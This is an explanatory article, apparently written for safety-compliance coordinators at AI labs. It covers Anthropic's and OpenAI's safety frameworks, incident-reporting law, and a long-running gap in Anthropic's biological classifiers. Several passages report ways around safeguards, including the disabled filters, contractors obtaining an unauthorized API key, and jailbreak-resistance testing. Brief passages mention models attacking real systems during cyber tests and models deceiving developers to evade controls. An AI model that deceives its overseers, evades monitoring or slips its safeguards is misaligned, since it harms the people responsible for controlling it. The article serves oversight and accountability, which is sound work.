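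The EU Code is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so a coordinator should work from the amended text.

GovAI found that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly matches what companies must include in California's quarterly risk reports and the EU's safety reports. Anthropic could reuse much of the analysis, but its Risk Reports can be six months apart, which is too infrequent for California's quarterly requirement.

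In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its RSP, for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that the RSP reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where the law differs. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the current RSP. If a new model is much better at hacking, a coordinator who tracks only the RSP could miss the resulting legal duties.

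OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. It serves as OpenAI's official framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. When OpenAI announced it, the company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. Marchetti (2026), *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports that critics noted OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI includes manipulation in the newer document, but calls its approach exploratory and relies more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

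The legal document also requires OpenAI, when it accepts a model's remaining risk, to record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If one reason is that only approved users can reach a feature, the coordinator needs a tracker entry to revisit the decision when the product team plans to widen access.

Both companies say they keep the two documents separate because they serve different purposes. Anthropic wants to keep the RSP focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. It also uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, whereas the laws define the term numerically. OpenAI's legal document, for example, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

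Separate documents also give the companies more freedom. Anthropic revised the RSP four times between April and July 2026. If it had been the company's legal framework, every material revision would have required a published justification within 30 days. A company may also prefer to keep its most ambitious promises out of a document that can lead to fines, though neither company gives this as a reason. The disadvantage is that the public may assume a regulator can enforce the voluntary document.

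### Grading the Roadmap in public

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap in February 2026 to push teams to finish safety work that competes with commercial priorities. The company keeps a dated log of changes on the Roadmap page and moves old goals to an archive. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves their wording, so anyone can compare what the company promised with what it later reported.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Original target | Result |
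|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Launch ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Launched, logged April 2; a follow-up phase slipped from May 15 to September 30 |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly unmet |
| Beat the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 |

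The jailbreak goal was Anthropic's clearest success, met almost three months early. In February, the company had only moderate confidence of meeting it. It had decided in advance that a report would assess whether its internal findings were more substantial in aggregate than those of the bounty participants. Its automated system then won or tied every comparison with the bounty's best entries.

A coordinator checking the evidence against the goal's wording would still have two concerns. The goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic describes a comparison only for the biological ones. Anthropic also compared its system with the best single entry for each question, which is a reasonable stand-in for the participants' "collective abilities" but might miss an attack that combined several people's ideas. Anthropic made the judgement itself and plans to publish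 a longer account. The result is strong enough that the goal was probably met in substance, but the tracker should link to the evidence on chemical weapons if it exists.

The security projects show why the log needs reasons as well as dates. Anthropic moved the deadline for one phase because it had shifted staff to a broad program of smaller security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It later corrected the page, which showed September 15 instead of September 30. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the work, although it had not focused on the physical security controls mentioned in the goal. The archive lists the goal as completed, so a coordinator who copied only the status would lose that qualification.

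The goal about Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how it wants its models to behave, had several parts. Anthropic kept the document current and used interpretability in its alignment assessments. It stress-tested its arguments for alignment less extensively than it had planned. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the Constitution because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. That may have been sensible, but a tracker should record a result for each part, since "retired" could describe either a success or a failure.

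Anthropic can also be generous when judging whether it has met a goal. In July, it announced that its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals, fulfilled its goal of publishing a roadmap for policymakers. GovAI criticizes Anthropic more generally for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. Outsiders can check some of those judgements because the archive keeps the old text.

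Two important goals are due on January 1, 2027. One is a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human involvement, at first on some of Anthropic's products. The other is central logging of all critical AI development, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic expected to finish most of its Roadmap goals before its AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. In November, before the logging deadline, it announced that its AI had met that threshold. The Roadmap date has not changed, but the coordinator has good reason to ask whether the work can finish sooner.

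### From RSP 3.0 to 3.4

After the Board approves a change to the RSP, Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog at the end of the document.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified that the research threshold means doubling AI progress, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
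| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the LTBT request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the LTBT |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules on reports about individual models |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Revised the research threshold again; introduced coverage dates; limited the fully unredacted Risk Report to a group of at least 200 employees; required disclosure of redactions; allowed several outside reviewers to divide a report |

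Some of these changes added oversight and others loosened rules, sometimes in the same version. In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of staff entitled to see the unredacted Risk Report, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. The new requirement to disclose redactions only formalized what Anthropic had already done in February.

When a new version of a framework arrives, the coordinator should compare it with the old one sentence by sentence. Anthropic posts a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for many versions. The coordinator closes each outdated entry as "superseded", links it to its replacement and checks whether any work in progress now has a different deadline. If the old entry were deleted, no one could tell later whether staff had followed the rules in force at the time.

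Small edits to a commitment can move its deadline by months. Until July 10, the Roadmap gave Anthropic 90 days after relevant internal updates to update its public Constitution. Anthropic then changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If staff revised the text on March 1 and deployed the model on June 1, the deadline would move from May 30 to August 30. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and the change has a practical reason, since a draft that no deployed model has used matters less to the public. The tracker still needs the new date.

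Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had weakened without a clear justification, and that without a changelog, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a retreat from a commitment. They noted that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

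Even a good changelog is incomplete. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met the research threshold, only the securities filing. Amodei described the steps in his November essay, such as the 14-day wait, as voluntary measures that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", and they are not in version 3.4 of the RSP. The coordinator should record them with the essay as their source and reclassify them if Anthropic adds them to the policy.

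### Late and missing system cards

Several disputes in 2025 concerned documents that companies published late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its model card, a document similar to a system card, on April 16, saying the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the pledge it made at the Seoul summit, and Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

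xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results. xAI published a model card in August.

Google and OpenAI each argued that their commitment didn't apply to the release in question, Google because its model was "experimental" and OpenAI because its model wasn't "frontier". The same problem could arise at Anthropic, which describes publishing a card with each new model family on its Transparency Hub. Someone could argue that a small update to an existing family doesn't need one. A coordinator should settle such questions when the company plans a release, because by launch day the easiest interpretation will be that no document is required.

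SB 53 has since left companies less room to argue about which releases need documentation. Developers must now publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and they can put the required information in a system card. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company can't decide for itself that a model above that threshold doesn't count. The law exempts access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company might therefore still call a release experimental, but it would have trouble arguing that a model open to millions of ordinary users was mainly a test.

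## Reporting to leadership, boards and regulators

A coordinator regularly reports to senior people on where each launch stands, which commitments are overdue, what the experts disagree about, and which teams lack the staff or computing power to finish their work. Executives may need these updates every week. Boards meet less often, and regulators mostly need to hear about serious incidents, sometimes within a day.

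### What executives, boards and trustees need

Suppose the executives have approved the invented Model K with conditions. The coordinator's weekly note to them might read:

> Model K is due for release on Tuesday. The strictest biology classifiers block our test requests on four of its five channels. Nobody has tested the fifth, the batch service, because its engineers are busy with another launch. The uplift trial has 96 of its 150 participants and will finish a week late unless we pay for a second laboratory. The dissenting biologist has replied to the policy owner and still thinks the model is past the threshold. We need your decision by Friday on whether to release on four channels or move the engineers so the fifth can be tested.

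Directors don't assign engineers, so they need less detail and a longer view. They should hear that the executives approved Model K with three conditions, that one is late and that a biologist dissented. They should also hear whether conditions often run late. One late trial is an ordinary delay, but if the last four launches all had one, the company may be setting conditions it can't meet.

| Audience | What it can do | What it needs to know |
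|---|---|---|
| Executives | Approve or delay a launch, move staff and money | Open problems, their causes, and the choice to make by a given date |
| Board or its safety committee | Question management, approve policy changes, and at OpenAI reverse a launch decision | Decisions already made, dissent, failed conditions, patterns of lateness or noncompliance |
| Anthropic's LTBT | Request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers | Plans for coming models, and which conclusions rest on weak or hidden evidence |

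Anthropic makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for giving the policy enough resources, so a shortage of testers belongs in the RSO's briefing even if no deadline has passed.

Anthropic promises to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) regularly on model training, capability tests, protections and risk analyses, but sets no interval. The trustees need each briefing early enough to act on it. The next Risk Report is due by February 14, 2027, so a briefing in early January would let them request an outside review while the experts are still drafting.

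OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Board's Safety and Security Committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI's newer legal framework also gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of the most serious risks for EU purposes. A coordinator working on a model sold in Europe may therefore need to keep two boards informed.

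### Channels for reporting noncompliance

Some problems won't appear in the coordinator's note, perhaps because the coordinator or the RSO caused them. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously or under their own names. They choose who receives the report from options that must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. Without that rule, an employee who thought the RSO had misread the policy might have to complain to the RSO, who has the authority to interpret it.

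Anthropic's quarterly updates to its Board must include reports that investigators could not substantiate. Directors can then notice if, say, six people have complained about the same team and the company dismissed them all. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, overlaps with these promises. It requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns about catastrophic risk or breaches of the law. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If Anthropic skipped a quarterly update, it could break the law as well as its own policy.

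The unredacted Risk Report gives at least 200 employees another way to find problems. All regular-clearance staff were still entitled to read the February report, but it omitted the platforms through which contractors used the models, and the gap described below stayed open until April. Readers can check what a document contains more easily than they can notice what it leaves out. A coordinator choosing the 200 should include people who run each system, since they are the most likely to notice that theirs is missing.

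At OpenAI, any employee can raise a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework under a separate policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI commits to investigating it. OpenAI's legal framework also includes a yearly self-assessment. If OpenAI finds that it has not adhered to the EU Code, it must write a plan to fix the problem.

### The gap in Anthropic's biological filters

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a deviation in which its biological classifiers did not run on contractor traffic for the eleven months up to April 2026. The company pays contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers, which helps train the models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concluded that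 many vendors could not have screened out even less skilled would-be weapon makers.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached any reviewer. Nobody could have found it later without returning to the raw transcripts.

Such a setting had a purpose, because the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed internal users and sufficiently trusted outsiders to work under access controls and monitoring instead of the full public safeguards. The contractors had neither substitute, because the vendors' screening was weak and the flag had disabled the monitoring.

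This also largely explains why routine tracking missed the problem. A tracker entry for "biological classifiers running" would have looked complete, since the classifiers did run on the public products. The February Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms as a place where risk could arise, so there was no reason to ask about them during drafting. Monitoring staff saw no alerts because there were no logs to generate them.

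A check that didn't depend on those logs might have worked, such as comparing the number of exchanges the models answered each month with the number the classifiers screened. The difference should have matched the approved exemptions. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day, which would have left a surplus of about 12 million a month that was hard to explain.

### Handling a deviation, step by step

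The Next Web describes the cause of the filter gap but not how staff found it. In April, the month the gap closed, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited another flaw on the same platforms to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. That tip may have led staff to the filter gap, though the published account does not connect the two. The coordinator should record who noticed a problem and when, partly because some legal deadlines run from that moment.

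Anthropic contained the API key problem within 90 minutes of receiving a tip about it and closed the access route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic found no theft of model weights or customer data. Almost all the exposure came before the tip, so faster detection would have reduced the risk far more than faster containment.

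In the filter case, staff also had to preserve the raw transcripts, which were the only record of what people had asked.

To assess the harm, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

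The result is reassuring if Sonnet 5 rarely misses a dangerous conversation. People can't easily check that by reading a sample of the exchanges it didn't flag. If they read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing, the true rate of misuse could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 133,000 bad exchanges in the whole set. Hiding known dangerous conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the model catches would be more informative.

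**Correcting earlier conclusions.** Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. A coordinator should then search every system card and safeguards document from the affected months for statements about the classifiers, because they may contain the same false assumption.

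**Internal notice.** The RSP's rules on notifying the Board take effect when someone reports noncompliance, but an engineer who finds a fault during routine work may not think of it as noncompliance. The coordinator can solve this by filing the fault through the noncompliance channel.

**Public disclosure.** Anthropic told the public on August 14, about four months after the gap closed. Its policy allowed this, since it generally reports deviations in the next Risk Report. While the gap was open, attackers could have learned from an announcement where to apply for work. That reason for waiting was much weaker after April. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, and an announcement in April would have let them start about four months sooner.

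Anthropic has described a relevant fix for a different set of incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, it said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents, and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The direct remedy for the contractor gap would be to separate blocking from logging, so that one setting can't disable both. Every exemption would also need an owner and an expiry date.

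The cybersecurity incidents had a similar detection problem. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, but a coordinator can reasonably respond to each competitor's disclosure by running the same search at their own company.

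### What must go to the authorities, and how fast

The main deadlines, in SB 53 as signed in 2025 and the EU Code as published that July, are short:

| Rules | Event | Limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
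| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour warning goes to a suitable authority such as the police. In Europe, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour limit when it takes effect on January 1.

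The definitions of a reportable incident differ as much as the deadlines. California's covers four kinds of event: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

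If staff discover on Friday, December 11 that someone has stolen the weights of a model sold in Europe, the company has to report the theft to the AI Office by Wednesday, December 16. California's 15-day reporting period doesn't start unless someone has been hurt.

Based on the published facts, the contractor filter gap fits none of California's four categories. Without Anthropic's voluntary rule on reporting deviations, the public might never have heard about it. The stolen API key is harder to classify. If the EU Code covered the models involved, lawyers would have had five days to decide whether unauthorized use of a model, without theft of its weights, was a "serious" breach.

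Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff assess how severe a possible incident is, notify the right teams, investigate and contain the problem, and may hold a retrospective. OpenAI says that it analyzes whether the law requires a report and then gathers information from the investigation for the authorities. It does not publish its internal time limits. When a report is due within two days, the lawyers can't wait for the investigation to finish, so the coordinator should bring them in as soon as staff suspect that a model was involved. A serious incident can also require OpenAI to update the safety report it gave to the EU.

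### Outside reviewers under the RSP

Outside reviewers can tell a board or the public things that management has missed or would rather leave out. Their ability to do this depends largely on what they are allowed to see and publish.

In a full external review under the RSP, Anthropic withholds information only if sharing it would break the law or forfeit legal rights over it. Reviewers assess whether the Risk Report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements. They may publish anything except confidential details such as a model's architecture, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic arranged METR's October review on different terms and could veto its publication.

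The LTBT can also ask for a private review. The trustees would learn the result, but outsiders might not know the review had taken place. The RSP has no procedure for settling a dispute over what counts as confidential.

Reviewers of a document can still miss what its drafters missed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every deployment. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. The contractor gap supports this argument, because no test of the model itself would have revealed that a filter was off on one route. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers this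 kind of access for safety reviews.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman made a similar promise in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organizations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements.

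| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run |
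| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site with a few models, including at least one internal model, and their raw reasoning |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training | Analysis of model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's new terms with Apollo have looser publication rules than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals limit what readers can judge. If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee, it must prove the point independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally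 before publishing. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff it sends. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A coordinator at OpenAI should log and answer every request promptly, since an unanswered one could look like a refusal. Disputes go from Transluce's contact at OpenAI to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly.

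Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because the July incidents involved such models. But the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. For internal models, the committee may be the only reader outside management, so the coordinator should put the findings on its agenda together with management's response.

Critics say the program falls short of the original promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors had narrow assignments and no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.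 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The restriction on conversations probably matters most, because in a case like Anthropic's filter gap, the person who knows about the flag may be an engineer management would never think to put on a list.

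### Rehearsing failures

Companies can also look for weak points before an incident. In 2024, Anthropic advertised for a risk manager to design and run "fire drills" and red-team exercises on RSP processes, though the advert is not evidence that any drill took place. The risk manager would also maintain confidential reporting channels, help investigate breakdowns and near misses, and support the RSO in briefing executives and the Board.

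The advert also mentions STPA, a safety engineering method for finding dangerous failures before an accident, and CAST, a related method for investigating one afterward. An analyst using STPA asks whether each control could fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or stop too soon. For a biological classifier, the analyst would ask on which routes it might never act and how anyone would find out. If people were relying on the logs for that, the analyst would ask whether anything could turn off the logs too. An engineer who knew about the contractor flag could have answered that quickly.

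A drill tests whether people respond as the plan assumes. With the RSO's permission, an engineer might turn off the classifiers for one test account that sends only harmless requests. The coordinator would then time how long people take to notice, restore the classifiers, tell the RSO and decide which legal deadlines would apply in a real case.

The staff on duty shouldn't know that the drill has begun. A drill that starts with an alert tests only what happens after the alert, which Anthropic handled in 90 minutes in April, but the contractor gap never produced an alert. At least one drill should fall on a holiday weekend, when a two-day legal deadline could pass before the usual people return. Another could send a test complaint about the RSO through the noncompliance channel to check that it reaches a member of the Board.

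## How much influence the coordinating work brings

Coordinators have almost no formal authority over a launch. A coordinator can take a problem to somebody senior or refuse to mark a task as finished, but neither step stops a release unless a decision-maker agrees.

Decision-makers depend on the coordinator for much of what they know, which gives the coordinator some practical influence. The coordinator can affect when a question reaches the agenda, how early people learn of a gap, how the evidence is described in the documents, and whom the company consults.

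### Four levers

If nobody puts a question on the agenda, the existing plan goes ahead by default. For example, Anthropic's duty to arrange full outside reviews of its Risk Reports begins only at the research threshold. Holden Karnofsky, the adviser to the RSO who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, thinks it should ideally begin at a somewhat lower level of ability. He attributes the later start partly to a shortage of time and the drafters' choice to work on other parts of the policy, so nobody had to argue against an earlier one. A coordinator planning the rewrite might have changed the rule by setting aside an afternoon to discuss it.

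Controlling the agenda gives a coordinator little influence when leaders settle things elsewhere, for example by announcing a release date or agreeing on the answer before the meeting. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the SAG, so a coordinator there can't hold back a release by keeping it off the SAG's schedule. Agendas also fill up with urgent business. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, resigned in October 2026. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report on his resignation essay, he wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes.

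Early warning matters because fixing a gap is usually more disruptive closer to release. Suppose the invented Model K lacks a classifier on one channel, and engineers need three weeks to build and test it. If the coordinator finds the gap five weeks before release, the engineers can finish with two weeks to spare. If the coordinator finds it one week before release, the company must either delay that channel by two weeks or open it unprotected. The danger is the same in both cases, but an executive who would have agreed to the fix immediately with five weeks left may refuse with one.

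Coordinators can only warn about gaps they know about. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters lasted eleven months because nobody responsible for tracking the filters knew that the contractor platforms were a separate route. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, in April 2025 that information about safety procedures there was very siloed: "I could never really tell what we had promised". The employee also couldn't tell who was doing the work. Early warning also fails if every engineer who could fix the gap is busy, and the coordinator then has to ask executives to move people.

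When evidence is uncertain, the wording of a question can decide what a company does. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it no longer felt able to make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-resourced randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The answer to both "Can we show that the risk is low?" and "Can we show that the risk is high?" would have been no. If a memo had been written around the first question, the company would have added safeguards, but with the second it might have done nothing.

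A framework sometimes settles which question to ask, but often leaves room for argument. Anthropic, for example, does not specify how confident it must be to decide that a model has crossed its research threshold. When a framework allows two versions of the question, a coordinator can put both in the memo so that the executives see which one they are answering. The coordinator will have less influence if the executives read the underlying results themselves, or if the experts who sign the document insist on different wording. A coordinator who slants a summary, even toward caution, will probably get away with it only once, because the experts will stop trusting the summaries.

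By choosing whom to consult, a coordinator can bring in facts that the people already involved don't know. An engineer who ran Anthropic's contractor platforms could have told the drafters of the February Risk Report about the missing filters if anyone had asked. The choice has little effect if everyone consulted answers to the executive who wants the launch, or if the decision-makers listen and then go ahead anyway. Each additional reviewer also takes time and increases the chance of a leak, so if a coordinator consults everybody about everything, teams will soon avoid the process.

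### What Karnofsky saw at Anthropic

Karnofsky has given the most detailed first-hand account of this influence. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind these policies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its RSP and joined full-time in January 2025, reporting to the RSO. When version 3.0 of the RSP came out in February 2026, he published a personal account of what the old policy had and had not achieved.

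He had helped invent the policy and had pushed for a year to rewrite it, so he had reason both to credit it with real effects and to emphasize the faults that his new version was meant to correct. He also had far higher standing than an ordinary program manager. His account is still useful because it describes particular pieces of work, including ones that went badly.

The clearest success was resistance to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. It required work from many departments:

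- Engineers had to build the classifiers into the production systems, keep them fast and cheap, and adapt them whenever those systems changed.
- Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions.
- Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections.

These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

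This kind of work needs a coordinator because a modest improvement in each team's reliability can greatly raise the chance that a protection works. Suppose a protection depends on six teams, and each has an 80% chance of doing its part without prompting. If the chances are independent, all six do their parts only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If regular meetings and reminders raise each team's chance to 95%, all six do their parts about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), nearly three times as often.

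At Anthropic, the RSO took part in many decisions that could weaken the classifiers and met regularly with people from different departments. Teams asked Karnofsky what the policy required. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the RSP, and he believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of resistance without something very much like the policy.

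Nobody can test that claim, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without an RSP. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort. He also called this work a success before staff found the contractor gap, in which the biological classifiers had been off on one large route since May 2025. He mentions partner platforms among the things that needed coordinating, but not the contractor platforms, and the coordination apparently worked on the routes that people were discussing.

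Karnofsky found that the RSP had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and capacity faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially on limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy two terabytes of weights.

Karnofsky thinks the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected the many small, dull improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required that even a skilled employee with authorized access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believes Anthropic would probably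 have met that weaker standard without the limits.

A coordinator could have avoided a lot of argument by asking the policy owner at the start which of the two meanings was right. The experience also suggests that a coordinator can efficiently push a company toward a goal that isn't the best one. Staff who track a few prominent measures should therefore ask the security team now and then what it has stopped doing so it could meet them.

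### Pressure to find that a model is below the threshold

Above ASL-3, staff generally understood the old RSP to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the next thresholds for weapons and automated research. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

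Karnofsky describes two consequences. First, planning lost its urgency, because staff had to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would fall short of the standard. Second, honest assessment became harder. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. GovAI also lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, and notes that it could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

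This pressure affects the documents a coordinator prepares. When the evidence is borderline, one person may ask for another test, a second for a softer adjective and a third for a narrower definition of the threshold. Each request can be reasonable, but if they all favor the same conclusion, the document will shift toward it. A coordinator can keep a list of the changes requested after the first draft, with the reason for each, and show it to the decision-makers.

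Outsiders can't measure how strong the pressure was, but later events are consistent with Karnofsky's account. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. In November, the company announced that it had met the new threshold, which no longer implied a pause. The models had improved a great deal in the meantime, which could explain the difference without any change in incentives.

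OpenAI kept its rule on halting development. With Astra, it slowed work early but made the formal finding only once it judged the safeguards adequate. A strict rule may therefore encourage caution before a finding and also delay the finding.

### Whether softer commitments still motivate people

The RSP rewrite may have changed how much leverage a coordinator has. Under the old version, a coordinator could warn that a late safeguard might force Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, but under the new one the coordinator can often warn only that Anthropic will have to report a missed goal.

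Critics think this removes the coordinator's best argument. GovAI reasons that the pause commitment made releasing a model without adequate protections more damaging to a company's reputation, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. GovAI expects that a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then defends the release will not cause the same reaction. By the same reasoning, a manager inside the company who diverts engineers from a safeguard now risks less.

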